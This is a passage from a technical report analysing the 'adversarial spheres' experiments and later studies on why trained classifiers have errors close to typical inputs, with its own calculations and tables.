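Gilmer and colleagues also argued that most errors of a reasonably accurate model are "adversarial" with respect to some data point, because after a small change to a typical misclassified point, the model would classify it correctly. They therefore saw "no hope of finding some identifying characteristic" that would reveal an attack.

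The claim about typical errors follows from applying the isoperimetric inequality to the correctly classified points instead. If these points make up 99% of the sphere, the region within 0.05 of them covers at least as much of the sphere as it would if the errors formed a cap. At n = 500, that leaves at most about 0.03% of the sphere uncovered. At least 97% of the errors of any such classifier therefore lie within 0.05 of a correctly classified point (own calculation), so typical errors found without an attack are just as close to correct points as those an attack finds.

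The conclusion that there is "no hope" of detecting adversarial examples is weaker. A detector that looks for improbable points is useless on the spheres, but a detector could use the classifier's behaviour instead. An attack that stops at the first error lands on the edge of an error region, where the classifier may be unsure, and a detector could flag low-confidence answers.

The theorem does limit how much such a detector can help. Let F be the set of errors that the detector misses. F is a set of points on the sphere, so the cap bound applies to it, with μ(F) in place of μ(E). If a classifier has a 1% error rate and its detector catches 90% of the errors, an attacker has to find one of the remaining 0.1%, and the upper bound on the average distance rises from 0.104 to 0.138. The detector thus raises the bound as much as an equal reduction in the error rate would. A detector can still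 be useful, but one that misses even a small share of errors cannot push all the undetected errors far from the data.

Both conclusions take the error rate as given. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the theorem reduces the question of why models are vulnerable to the question of why they make even a small number of errors. The geometry of the sphere doesn't explain these errors, because a classifier without errors exists. To see how a model can be almost perfect and still wrong in many directions, they analyzed a network simple enough that they could calculate its errors.

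## The quadratic network, whose errors can be calculated

Gilmer and colleagues could search the ReLU network for errors and draw slices through it, but its decision boundary has no usable formula. They therefore trained a second model, the quadratic network, whose boundary does have one. It has a single hidden layer, and each of its h hidden units squares its input instead of applying the ReLU rule. The layer multiplies the input x by an h × n weight matrix W₁ and squares each of the h results. The network then adds up the squares, multiplies the sum by a number w and adds a number b, the output bias:

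logit(x) = w·Σ_j (W₁x)_j² + b.

As in the ReLU network, a sigmoid turns this number, the logit, into a probability, and a positive logit means the network predicts the outer sphere. The trainable parameters are W₁, w and b, which total 500,002 numbers when n = 500 and there are 1,000 hidden units.

### From the weights to an ellipsoid

Singular value decomposition is a standard way of splitting a matrix into simple steps. It writes W₁ as USVᵀ. Vᵀ rotates the input (possibly with a reflection), S stretches each rotated axis by a factor s_i, which is zero or positive, and U rotates the result. The sum of squares in the logit is the squared length of W₁x, and U does not change lengths. With z = Vᵀx for the rotated input, the sum becomes

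Σ_j (W₁x)_j² = ‖USz‖² = ‖Sz‖² = Σ_i s_i² z_i².

The decision boundary is where the logit equals zero, so w·Σ_i s_i² z_i² = −b. Dividing both sides by −b gives

Σ_i α_i z_i² = 1, where α_i = −w s_i²/b.

This is an ellipsoid centred on the origin, with half-axes of length 1/√α_i. (The coefficients α_i are unrelated to the α in the cap bound.) In any sensible solution, w is positive and b is negative, so no coefficient is negative. The network then assigns a point to the outer sphere when Σα_i z_i² is greater than 1.

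The data are spread evenly in all directions, so z has the same distribution as x. The error rate therefore depends only on the n coefficients, not on the ellipsoid's rotation. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) counts about n² numbers for the rotation and n for the axis lengths. Because the boundary is so simple, an attacker who can only submit inputs and see the answers needs on the order of n² queries.

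### When the ellipsoid makes no errors

On the inner sphere, the squares z_i² add up to 1, so the sum Σα_i z_i² is a weighted average of the coefficients α_i and can take any value between the smallest and the largest. The network therefore classifies the whole inner sphere correctly only if no coefficient is above 1. On the outer sphere, the squares add up to R², so the sum is R² times a weighted average, and the network classifies that whole sphere correctly only if no coefficient is below 1/R².

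The quadratic network is thus error-free exactly when every α_i lies between 1/R² and 1, or between 0.592 and 1 for R = 1.3. This means the ellipsoid has to fit between the two spheres. The ideal boundary at radius 1.15 corresponds to α_i = 0.756 in every direction.

The network can make errors even when its coefficients have a suitable average, because individual coefficients can be too large or too small. For example, with n = 4, coefficients of 1.2, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 average 0.8. An inner point whose four squared coordinates all equal ¼ gives a sum of 0.8, and the corresponding outer point gives 1.69 × 0.8 = 1.35, so the network classifies both correctly. But an inner point on the first axis gives 1.2, so the network places it on the outer sphere. An outer point on the fourth axis gives 1.69 × 0.5 = 0.845, so the network places it on the inner sphere.

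In four dimensions, many random points lie close to an axis, and this network misclassifies about 12% of the inner sphere and 6% of the outer one. Now repeat the same four values 25 times to fill 100 dimensions, or 125 times to fill 500. Half of the coefficients are still wrong, and the ends of those axes are still misclassified. But a random point now has its squared length spread over all the axes, so its weighted average stays close to 0.8. The error rate on the inner sphere is below one in a million at n = 100 and below 10⁻³⁰ at n = 500. (These are own calculations; the last two figures are strict upper limits from a Chernoff bound.)

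### Estimating the error rate from the coefficients

Gilmer and colleagues used the central limit theorem to turn the coefficients into an error rate. Write a random inner point as u/‖u‖, where the entries of u are independent standard normal numbers, so that z_i² = u_i²/‖u‖². The network misclassifies the point when Σα_i z_i² > 1. Multiplying both sides by ‖u‖² = Σu_i² and collecting terms turns this into

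X = Σ_i (α_i − 1) u_i² > 0.

The terms of X are independent, and each u_i² has mean 1 and variance 2. The mean and variance of X are therefore

m = Σ_i (α_i − 1) and v = 2 Σ_i (α_i − 1)².

If n is large and no single term dominates, X is approximately Gaussian, and the probability that it exceeds zero is about Φ(m/√v). An accurate network has coefficients well below 1 on average, so m is strongly negative and the estimated probability is small. The same calculation applies to the outer sphere, with 1/R² in place of 1 and the inequality reversed.

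This derivation follows the paper's appendix. The formula in the main text uses the variance where it should use the standard deviation, and it has the wrong sign inside Φ. As printed, it would give every accurate network an error rate above one half.

According to the estimate, a network is very accurate if its coefficients average about (1 + 1/R²)/2, halfway between the two limits, and do not vary too much. At n = 500, coefficients with an average of 0.796 and a standard deviation of 0.28 give an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰ on both spheres (own calculation). Each limit is only 0.204 from that average, so a large share of these coefficients would fall outside the limits.

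Gilmer and colleagues found that the estimate closely matched the measured error rate wherever the rate was high enough to measure with 10 million samples. They warned that the estimate's accuracy is unclear for much rarer errors, where they were applying the theorem to the tail of the distribution. They also tried to prove an upper bound on the error rate using concentration inequalities, but the bounds were too weak to be useful.

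The warning is justified because the estimate can be too high or too low by many orders of magnitude. The table compares the estimate with the exact error rate on the inner sphere for three made-up sets of coefficients at n = 500 (own calculations).

| Coefficients | Central-limit estimate | Exact error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 equal to 0.756 | 10⁻⁵⁶ | 0 |
| 250 equal to 1.08 and 250 equal to 0.51 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁴¹ |
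| One equal to 3 and 499 equal to 0.75 | 10⁻⁴⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The ideal boundary makes no errors, but a Gaussian always has some probability above zero, so the estimate never reaches zero. In the second row, all 500 coefficients are wrong, yet the estimate is still far too pessimistic. In the third row, a single term dominates the tail of X, and large values are much more common than a Gaussian would predict. An estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ therefore shows little more than that errors are too rare to find by sampling.

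### What training found

Gilmer and colleagues first trained a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units at n = 500 on unlimited fresh data, with the same settings as for the ReLU network. All 500 coefficients ended up between 0.592 and 1. Since the coefficients determine the whole boundary, this proves that the network makes no errors on either sphere. A search that found no errors in the ReLU network could not have proved that it makes none.

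The result changed when they drew one million points in advance and trained on those repeatedly. A million steps of 50 points each made about 50 passes through the data (own calculation). The network classified 10 million new points from each sphere without an error, but most of its coefficients were outside the allowed range. Each coefficient above 1 produces a patch of errors around each end of its axis on the inner sphere, and each coefficient below 0.592 does the same on the outer sphere.

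The paper is inconsistent about how many coefficients were wrong. In the later version, the main text gives 325 out of 500 and an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, while the histogram's caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. The main text of the January 2018 version also gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹, so the caption may be left over from an earlier run. The caption in that version also gives the training set as 100,000 points, while the text gives a million. Either 65% or 79% of the coefficients were wrong, and in both cases a test on 20 million points could not distinguish this network from a perfect one.

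The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* cites the run as some evidence that gradient descent being "dumb" may contribute to adversarial examples, together with the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. The run with unlimited data qualifies this, because the same algorithm found a perfect boundary there. However, a further experiment shows that gradient descent does not necessarily stay at a perfect boundary once it has one.

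### Training away from a perfect solution

For this experiment, Gilmer and colleagues returned to the fixed training set but started the network with all 500 coefficients correct. It initially gave inner points a probability of 0.0016 of lying on the outer sphere, and outer points a probability of 0.9994. If all the coefficients were equal, the boundary implied by these probabilities would have a radius of 1.15, the ideal value (own calculation).

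They then continued training and tracked the average loss on test points as well as the worst loss that an attack could find. The average loss fell, while the worst loss rose rapidly. After 1,000 steps, the attack could find adversarial examples again. The number of wrong coefficients grew at a similar rate to the worst loss.

The cross-entropy loss allows this because a correctly classified point still has a positive loss unless the network is completely certain. The gradient is therefore not zero even when the network makes no errors, and training continues to change the weights. Here the average loss started at about 0.001 (own calculation). Doubling both w and b would leave the boundary where it is but greatly reduce the loss by making every answer more confident.

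Some of these changes can push a coefficient out of range with almost no effect on the average loss. If one coefficient rises from 0.757 to 1.05, the logit of a random inner point rises by only about 0.016 on average, from −6.44 to −6.42, because on average only 1/500 of the point's squared length lies along that axis. The loss on the inner sphere goes up by less than 2%, and the loss on the outer sphere goes down by a similar proportion. But at the points where that axis meets the inner sphere, the logit rises from −6.4 to +1.3, so the network misclassifies them and their loss is about 1,000 times higher (own calculations). Random points almost never fall close enough to these to change the average loss much.

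With a fixed training set, chance differences between directions in the sample probably determine which coefficients rise and which fall. These differences average out over fresh points from the whole sphere, which is consistent with the perfect result from unlimited data.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes the same weakness in terms of information theory. Minimising cross-entropy maximises a lower bound on how much information the network's internal representation carries about the label. Once part of the input predicts the label well enough, the loss gives no incentive to use the rest, even if the rest also depends on the label. On the spheres, every coordinate contributes to a point's length and so to its true label.

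### High accuracy from part of the input

Gilmer and colleagues considered a simplified model that uses only k of the n coordinates, to see how much of the input a classifier can ignore. The model adds up the squares of those k coordinates and compares the sum with a threshold. It always has errors, because its coefficients for the other n − k coordinates are zero, which is below 1/R². If an outer point is zero in all k coordinates the model uses, the sum is zero and the model places the point on the inner sphere.

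Random points very rarely look like that. Suppose the model uses 250 of 500 coordinates. The squares of those coordinates sum to 0.5 on average for a random inner point, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, and to about 0.845 for a random outer point, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. A threshold near 0.63 is about four standard deviations from both averages, and the estimated error rate is about 4 in 100,000. With 1,000 of 2,000 coordinates, the averages stay the same but the standard deviations halve, and the estimate falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ (own calculations).

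The share of coordinates needed for a given error rate therefore falls as the dimension grows, as Gilmer and colleagues showed in a plot. The table gives the share needed for an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴ with the best threshold, calculated for this report using their central-limit formula.

| Dimension n | Share of coordinates needed | Share the model can ignore |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82% | 18% |
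| 1,000 | 67% | 33% |
| 2,000 | 49% | 51% |
| 3,000 | 38% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 15% | 85% |

The published example does not agree with the formula. According to the later version of the paper, a model at n = 2,000 can ignore 62% of the dimensions and have an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴. The formula gives about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for that case, and the exact distribution of the sum gives a rate of the same order. With 62% ignored, the formula reaches 10⁻¹⁴ only at n = 3,000 (own calculations). In the January version, the example model ignores half of 3,000 dimensions, and 10⁻¹⁴ is too high for that case. In all of these cases, a model can ignore at least half of the dimensions and still have a very low error rate.

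Gilmer and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units on spheres in 2,000 dimensions. With h hidden units, at most h of the stretching factors s_i can be above zero, so at least 1,000 of this network's 2,000 factors were zero. It would need twice as many units to be perfect, yet its estimated error rates were 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one. They concluded that a network with a very low error rate may be much smaller than one with no errors. A test set is therefore unlikely to show that a network is too small to be perfect.

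### Moving points along unused directions

An attacker who knows which directions a classifier doesn't use can find adversarial examples without a gradient search. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) built a classifier that computes a point's length from 490 of its 500 coordinates and compares it with a threshold. They set the threshold halfway between the largest such length among the inner training points and the smallest among the outer ones. The classifier's accuracy on test samples was nearly 100%.

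Every point on the outer sphere can nonetheless be turned into an error in two steps:

1. Shrink the 490 used coordinates until their combined length is below the threshold.
2. Stretch the ten unused coordinates until the total length is 1.3 again.

The new point is still on the outer sphere, but the classifier assigns it to the inner one. For a threshold of 1.15, a typical outer point has to move about 0.44 to be misclassified, while a random outer point is misclassified with a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻²¹ (own calculations). The network makes no errors on the inner sphere, because the vector of coordinates it uses has length at most 1 there.

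The attacker can also start from a point on the inner sphere, keep the 490 coordinates the classifier uses fixed, and stretch the other ten until the point's length is 1.3. This puts it on the outer sphere, so the true label changes, but the classifier's output doesn't. Jacobsen and colleagues call this an invariance-based adversarial example, whereas the usual perturbation-based kind changes the classifier's output but not the true label. On the spheres, both attacks end at outer points that the classifier labels as inner, so they reveal the same errors from different starting points. The classifier would look perfectly robust if it were tested only by perturbing inner points.

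This classifier was constructed by hand, but trained quadratic networks can have the same fault. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, trained one with 90 hidden units on spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 0.8 and 1.0. After 64 million training points, its error rate on 100,000 random points was below 10⁻⁴. Because it had only 90 hidden units, ten of the 100 input directions had no effect on its output. Tang and colleagues moved a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only its components in those ten directions, so the network's output stayed exactly the same.

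Their formula for the ten values treats the whole squared length of the original point as if it lay in the 90 used directions, so a typical point ends up at a length of about 0.97 instead of 1.0 (own calculation). Choosing the ten values to supply the length that is actually missing corrects this without changing the network's output.

The fault also occurs in networks with enough units. In a 2018 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a deep network whose layers can all be run backwards, so the input can be reconstructed from the network's final values. They used 100 dimensions and placed the spheres much farther apart, at radii of 1 and 10. The network reached 100% accuracy using only a few of its final values.

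They then combined the values that determined the network's answer for one point with the unused values of another, and ran the network backwards to obtain a new input. In the plane through this input and the original point, they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer. A second classifier, trained afterwards on only the unused values, did not have this weakness in the same plane. The network's final values therefore still contained the information needed for the correct answer, but the network did not use it.

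## How close trained networks come to the bound

Gilmer and colleagues measured the error rate and the average distance to the nearest error for many trained networks and plotted the results against the cap bound.

### Sixty networks and the cap curve

They trained three architectures at n = 500:

- a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, the design of their first experiment;
- a ReLU network with eight hidden layers of 2,000 units, which has 29 million parameters;
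- a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units.

Each architecture was trained on sets of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 100,000 points, and on an unlimited supply of new points. Four runs of each combination, with different random initial weights, produced 60 networks.

Gilmer and colleagues measured every network several times during training, so each one contributes several points to the plot. They estimated the error rate from a million random points. To estimate the distance to the nearest error, they ran the manifold attack from 100 random starting points, with up to 1,000 steps of 0.001. These steps were a tenth the size of those used on the first network, so the search overshot the edge of an error region by less. The plot shows errors on the inner sphere only.

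Gilmer and colleagues found that the measured distance was "always close to what is theoretically optimal" for the observed error rate. This held for all three architectures, and they were surprised that an eight-layer network behaved so much like the far simpler quadratic one. In the abstract of their 2018 workshop paper, they also wrote that the error sets of all the architectures they trained "naturally approach this theoretical bound".

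Some points lie slightly above the curve, though no network can beat the true bound. Gilmer and colleagues attribute this to noise in both estimates and to the attack sometimes missing the closest error, which can only make the measured distance too large. The choice of starting points adds an error of about 0.004 in either direction, or 4% of the bound at a 1% error rate (own calculation). At high error rates, a point can also lie above the plotted curve, Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n, without beating the bound, because this formula gives slightly less than the true average distance to a cap.

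### Networks too accurate to plot

The plot includes a snapshot only if the network made at least one error on the million random points. Networks trained on 10,000 points or more eventually made none, so their later snapshots are missing. The plot therefore covers error rates down to about one in a million, where the bound is 0.21. It contains no evidence about the most puzzling networks, which make no errors on any practical test set but still have errors close to most points.

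The cut-off also distorts the points nearest to it. A network with a true error rate of 2 in 10 million has about an 18% chance of making at least one error on a million points. If it does, its estimated error rate is at least one in a million, five times the true rate, and the bound at that rate is 6% lower than the bound at the true rate (own calculations), so the network would look closer to optimal than it is.

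### The first network falls short

The network from the first experiment is one of those too accurate to plot. Its average distance to the nearest error was 0.18, and it classified all 10 million random points on the inner sphere correctly. These two numbers imply that it does not reach the bound (the calculations here are this report's own).

If the network's errors formed a single cap, an average distance of 0.18 to the nearest error at n = 500 would give Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) = 0.18 × √500 ≈ 4.02, so the cap would cover about 3 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere. A sample of 10 million points would then be expected to contain roughly 300 errors. The actual sample contained none, which would have a probability of about e⁻³⁰⁰ if the errors formed such a cap.

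The bound for this network is at least 0.22, and the measured distance is at most about 80% of the bound. The errors must therefore be much rarer than a cap at the measured distance would be, and closer to typical points than their rarity requires. Noise from using 100 starting points is too small to close the gap, and correcting for the attack would widen it.

The shortfall could be much larger. Gilmer and colleagues report that the network's average loss on new points fell below 10⁻⁹. A misclassified point has a loss of at least 0.69, so if the true average were that low, the error rate on the inner sphere would be below 3 in a billion and the bound would be at least 0.26. However, they estimated this loss from random points, and an estimate from a sample without errors doesn't include the loss that rare errors would add.

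The same check isn't possible at n = 100, where the distance levelled off at about 0.7. A cap at that distance would cover about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the sphere, so no feasible sample would be large enough to determine whether the errors were rarer than that.

### Why a warped ellipsoid lands near the curve

For the quadratic network, the coefficients α_i determine both the distance and the error rate, so they also determine how close the network should be to the curve. The derivation is original to this report and holds to first order, for small distances.

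Let a be the average of the coefficients α_i and s their standard deviation. The network computes Q = Σα_i z_i² and misclassifies a point on the inner sphere when Q is above 1. At a typical point on that sphere, Q is close to a, so the attacker has to raise it by about 1 − a.

1. The gradient of Q has components 2α_i z_i. Removing the part that points straight outwards leaves 2(α_i − Q)z_i.
2. At a typical point the squares z_i² average 1/n, so the length of this remaining part is about 2s. Each unit of movement along the sphere therefore raises Q by 2s.
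3. The nearest error is then at a distance of about (1 − a)/(2s).

The error rate also depends on a and s. Over the inner sphere, Q has mean a and a standard deviation of about s√(2/n). If Q is roughly Gaussian, the error rate is about the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds (1 − a)/(s√(2/n)). Dividing that threshold by √n gives the cap bound for this error rate, (1 − a)/(√2·s).

The ratio of the two distances is 1/√2, or about 0.71, whatever the values of a and s. A quadratic network with many wrong coefficients should have its errors about 30% closer than the greatest distance the bound allows. The central-limit formula of Gilmer and colleagues gives almost the same ratio when s is large compared with 1 − a, which is true of any network whose error rate is low enough to be interesting but high enough to plot. At an error rate of one in a million, s is already more than three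 times 1 − a.

An average distance 30% below the curve corresponds to a large difference in error rate, because dividing the threshold by √2 raises the Gaussian tail probability to roughly its square root. An ellipsoid with a 0.1% error rate has an average distance of 0.098, the same as a cap with a 1.4% error rate.

Such a network could therefore become more robust without lowering its error rate. Gathering the errors of that ellipsoid into one cap would raise the average distance to the nearest error from 0.098 to 0.138. If the decision boundary stayed an ellipsoid, the network would need an error rate about 160 times lower to get the same gain.

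The ratio can be checked on a network simple enough to solve exactly, with 250 coefficients of 1.08 and 250 of 0.51. Its error rate on the inner sphere is about 10⁻⁴¹. A typical point is 0.40 from the nearest error, compared with 0.58 if the errors formed a cap of the same measure, so the ratio is 0.69. The first-order formula alone gives a distance of 0.36 instead of 0.40.

The approximation fails in a few situations:

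- When all the coefficients are in the allowed range, there are no errors, but the formula still gives a distance. Coefficients spread evenly between 0.6 and 1 would give 0.87.
- When one coefficient is far out of range, the average slope is a poor guide. With one coefficient of 3 and 499 of 0.75, the formula gives 1.22, but the real distance is about 0.30, because Q climbs faster and faster as a point moves towards the bad axis. The ratio to the bound is then about 0.91.
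- In low dimensions, a typical point does not have its squared length spread evenly over the axes, so neither step of the derivation holds.

### What agreement between architectures implies

A quadratic network squares its inputs, so it always gives x and −x the same label. Every patch of errors therefore has a matching patch on the opposite side of the sphere, and the error set can't be a single cap. The table compares the bound with two arrangements of errors that a quadratic network can produce. The figures are for n = 500 and use the Gaussian approximation (own calculations).

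| Error rate | One cap (the bound) | Two opposite caps | Ellipsoid with many wrong axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.104 | 0.080 | 0.074 |
| 0.1% | 0.138 | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.191 | 0.162 | 0.135 |

In the second arrangement, all the errors are around the two ends of one axis, while in the third they are spread over combinations of many axes. Yet at any given error rate, the distances for these arrangements differ by less than a third, and the bound changes only slowly with the error rate. Networks with different boundaries can therefore fall in the same narrow band of the plot.

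The networks' similar results rule out error sets made of fine, scattered pieces, which could put an error 40 times closer to a typical point than the bound requires. A network with 29 million parameters could in principle represent such a set, but training did not produce one. Gilmer and colleagues read the results as evidence that the networks' decision boundaries have similar geometry. The results don't fully support this, because an error rate and an average distance don't determine which directions the errors lie in, how many separate regions they form, or how the boundary curves. Both measurements also cover only errors on the sphere, and the first network had closer errors off it.

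The 60 networks also shared a loss function and a data distribution, so this shared training could account for some of the similarity. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues measured boundaries directly for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026). Around each of 100 test images, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also computed how strongly the boundary curved at these points.

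Two architectures with different accuracy had similar boundary curvatures and similar distances from the images to the boundary. The training method mattered much more. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs perturbed to raise its loss, moved the same architecture's boundary farther from the images and made it flatter. If the spheres behave the same way, we should expect three architectures trained alike to agree, and changing the training method would be a harder test of whether networks stay near the curve.

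### Later experiments on the spheres

A literature search found no replication of the 60-model comparison, and no plot of another architecture or of an adversarially trained network against the cap curve. Several papers trained other models on the spheres but measured different things.

Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, used logistic regression on the squares of the 500 coordinates. This is a quadratic network without the rotation, so its boundary is an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes. When trained on 1,000 points, the model made no errors on 100,000 validation points, but a search along the spheres found points that it misclassified with more than 99% confidence. With a large training set, it had no adversarial examples.

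Bekasov and Murray then averaged the predictions of 1,000 models drawn from a Bayesian posterior, which weights models by how well they fit the data and a prior assumption. The highest confidence in a wrong label they could find fell from 99.9% to 56%. A prior that assumes the 500 coefficients are similar to one another brought it down to 34%. Because the task has only two classes, a value below 50% means the search no longer found any errors. They reported no distances, so neither model can be placed on the plot.

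*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) rebuilt the dataset and the two-layer ReLU network to compare ordinary weights with one-bit weights. It made the task harder than the original by drawing training points from only half of the sphere and test points from all of it. In its two-dimensional example, the one-bit network's boundary stayed rounder than the ordinary network's, which sagged where training data were missing.

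The first network of Gilmer and colleagues used batch normalisation. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) found that, on the spheres, batch normalisation makes a two-layer ReLU network less robust and its training less stable. It could therefore account for some of the first network's shortfall from the bound, but nobody appears to have tested this by measuring distances along the sphere with and without batch normalisation.

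#### Adversarial training

According to *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Gilmer and colleagues showed that it is extremely difficult to train robust networks on the spheres in high dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues trained none of their sphere networks on adversarial examples, so their experiments show this only for ordinary training.

Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020), in *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*, did. They kept the 500 dimensions, the radii of 1 and 1.3 and the two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units, but left out batch normalisation. They trained five networks with each of three methods:

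- ordinary training on new random points;
- adversarial training, with shifts of up to 0.005 per coordinate, which can add up to a distance of about 0.11 (own calculation);
- ordinary training plus a penalty that rewards the network when its gradient points straight at the other sphere.

They then measured the median distance an attack had to move a test point, in any direction, to fool the network. For the ideal classifier, this distance is 0.15.

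| Training method | Accuracy on 1,000 test points | Median distance to an error, any direction | Alignment of the gradient with the radial direction (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.099 | 0.659 |
| Adversarial | 100% | 0.126 | 0.851 |
| Ordinary with penalty | 100% | 0.133 | 0.886 |

Adversarial training raised the median distance by about a quarter, to 84% of the maximum. A gradient-free attack had to move points farther than the gradient attack did, so the gain does not seem to come from misleading gradients. In every row, the distance is almost exactly 0.15 times the alignment. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues had predicted this relationship for a boundary that is flat near the data, since the distance to such a boundary shrinks as it tilts away from the sphere's surface.

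The ordinary networks were much less accurate than Gilmer and colleagues' first network. One possible reason is that Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues kept the version of each network that was most robust on 200 validation points, which may not have been the most accurate.

These distances can't be compared with the cap curve, because the attack could leave the sphere. An error on the sphere is also an error in the surrounding space, so the distance along the sphere is at least as large as the one in the table, and it could be much larger. Taken at face value, a median of 0.126 and the isoperimetric inequality together imply that at most about 0.24% of the inner sphere is misclassified (own calculation), which is about what a perfect score on 1,000 test points already suggests. They also did not search for errors on the spheres themselves, so it is unknown whether adversarial training removes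 those errors, makes them rarer or just moves them.

De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, compared adversarial training with certified training, which trains a network against a provable overestimate of the damage a shift can do. Their spheres had only ten dimensions, and their radii differed by 20. The networks had one hidden layer of 100 units and were trained on 500 points. For shifts of length 5, the error rate on unshifted points was up to 25 percentage points higher with certified training than with adversarial training, and the error rate under attack was up to 45 points higher. The ideal boundary is 10 from every point, so a perfect classifier would withstand shifts twice as long.

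The difference between the two methods grew as the shifts got larger and as the gap between the spheres got smaller. De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute it to hidden units that a permitted shift can switch on or off, because the overestimate is loosest for those units. In ten dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface stays far from the equator, so an error rate alone does not guarantee that most points have errors nearby.

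## Why trained networks leave errors: angles, output bias and ignored directions

The cap bound does not explain why a trained network makes any errors at all. For the quadratic network, Gilmer and colleagues showed that training on a fixed set of points can push coefficients out of range while the average loss keeps falling. Later researchers trained other kinds of network on the same task and found errors that random testing misses.

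### A misclassified copy of the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, used the spheres to study why networks with far more weights than training points still do well on new data. Their spheres had 1,000 dimensions and radii of 1 and 1.1, a gap one third as wide as in the original dataset. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on between 4,096 and 65,536 points, and stopped once it classified 99% of them by a wide margin. The network had about 100 million weights, or at least 1,500 for every training point (own calculation).

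The network's error rate on new points fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of training points, so 16 times as much data cut it to about a quarter.

Nagarajan and Kolter then built what this report calls the projected training set. They moved every training point along the line through the centre until it reached the other sphere, and gave it that sphere's label. The network misclassified all of these points, even when there were about 60,000 of them, although it had not trained on any of them.

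The result is odd because the projected training set looks exactly like a fresh sample. The training points are distributed uniformly on both spheres, so their projections are too. If a network misclassifies 1% of new points, a fresh sample of 65,536 should contain about 655 errors, but the network misclassifies all 65,536 projected points. The only difference is that the projected points were computed from the data the network was trained on.

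Nagarajan and Kolter drew two-dimensional slices of the decision boundary to show how this happens. The boundary in a slice through two training points bends so far around each one that the nearest point on the other sphere is on the wrong side. The boundary in a slice through two new points is irregular but very probably stays between the spheres.

### Why this defeats uniform-convergence bounds

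Most theoretical guarantees about a classifier's error on new data rely on uniform convergence. This means that for all but a small fraction δ of possible training sets, every classifier in some collection has nearly the same error rate on the training set as on the whole distribution. The guarantee therefore holds for whichever classifier in the collection training produces. A smaller collection gives a tighter guarantee, so Nagarajan and Kolter considered the smallest one possible, which contains only the networks that training produces.

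Even this version fails. A training set S and its projected copy S′ are equally likely draws, and the guarantee can exclude only a fraction δ of training sets, which must be the same ones for every network. When δ is small, there is some S for which both S and S′ remain and the network trained on S behaves as usual. That network's true error rate is close to zero, but its error rate on S′ is 100%. The guarantee has to allow for a difference of nearly 100 percentage points, so it gives no useful bound on any network's error.

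Nagarajan and Kolter proved the corresponding misclassification for a linear classifier on a different dataset, in which a few coordinates determine the label and many others contain noise. Reversing the sign of the noise produces the bad copy of that training set. For the ReLU network on the spheres, they showed the misclassification only in experiments.

They also noted that the argument applies only to two-sided guarantees, which bound the difference between the two error rates in both directions. A one-sided guarantee only has to rule out networks that do worse on new data than on the training set, so a network that does far better on new data than on S′ does not violate it. According to Nagarajan and Kolter, though, the existing techniques are all two-sided in effect.

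### How these errors differ from those of the manifold attack

The manifold attack searches along one sphere for a point where the network's answer changes but the true label does not. A projected training point is computed directly from a training point, without a search. The network gives both points the same answer, even though their true labels differ.

Each projected point is 0.1 from a training point of the opposite class, but a new point on the outer sphere is typically about 1.45 from the nearest of the roughly 33,000 projected points there (own calculation). The projected points alone therefore don't make the average distance to the nearest error small. Each has a region of errors around it, but Nagarajan and Kolter did not measure how far these regions extend, which determines whether they come close to typical points.

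### A network without biases errs on half the data

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann explained the projected training set in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, starting from how a ReLU network's output changes when its input grows or shrinks.

A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying the input by a positive number c multiplies the output by c. If no layer adds a constant, called a bias, the same is true of the whole network. The sign of the network's output, and therefore the predicted class, is then the same at every point on a ray from the centre.

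Each ray from the origin crosses both spheres, once at length 1 and once at length R. A network without biases gives both crossing points the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. If the classes are equally likely, its error rate is exactly 50%, regardless of its training or number of units (own derivation).

Such a network could still fit its training set perfectly. Two random training points almost never lie on the same ray, so the network can memorise a label for each direction in the training set. It would then misclassify every projected training point.

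Nagarajan and Kolter's network had a low error rate on new points, so it can't have been this extreme and must have used at least one bias. The remaining question is how a network can have enough bias to classify new points correctly but not enough for the projected training points.

### Adding a constant to the output

Bachmann and colleagues studied a ReLU network in which only the output layer has a bias. They let the number of units in each layer go to infinity, because the result of training then has an exact formula. In this limit, training with squared error is equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts the output for a new point from its similarity to each training point. Their theory covers both training all the layers and training only the last.

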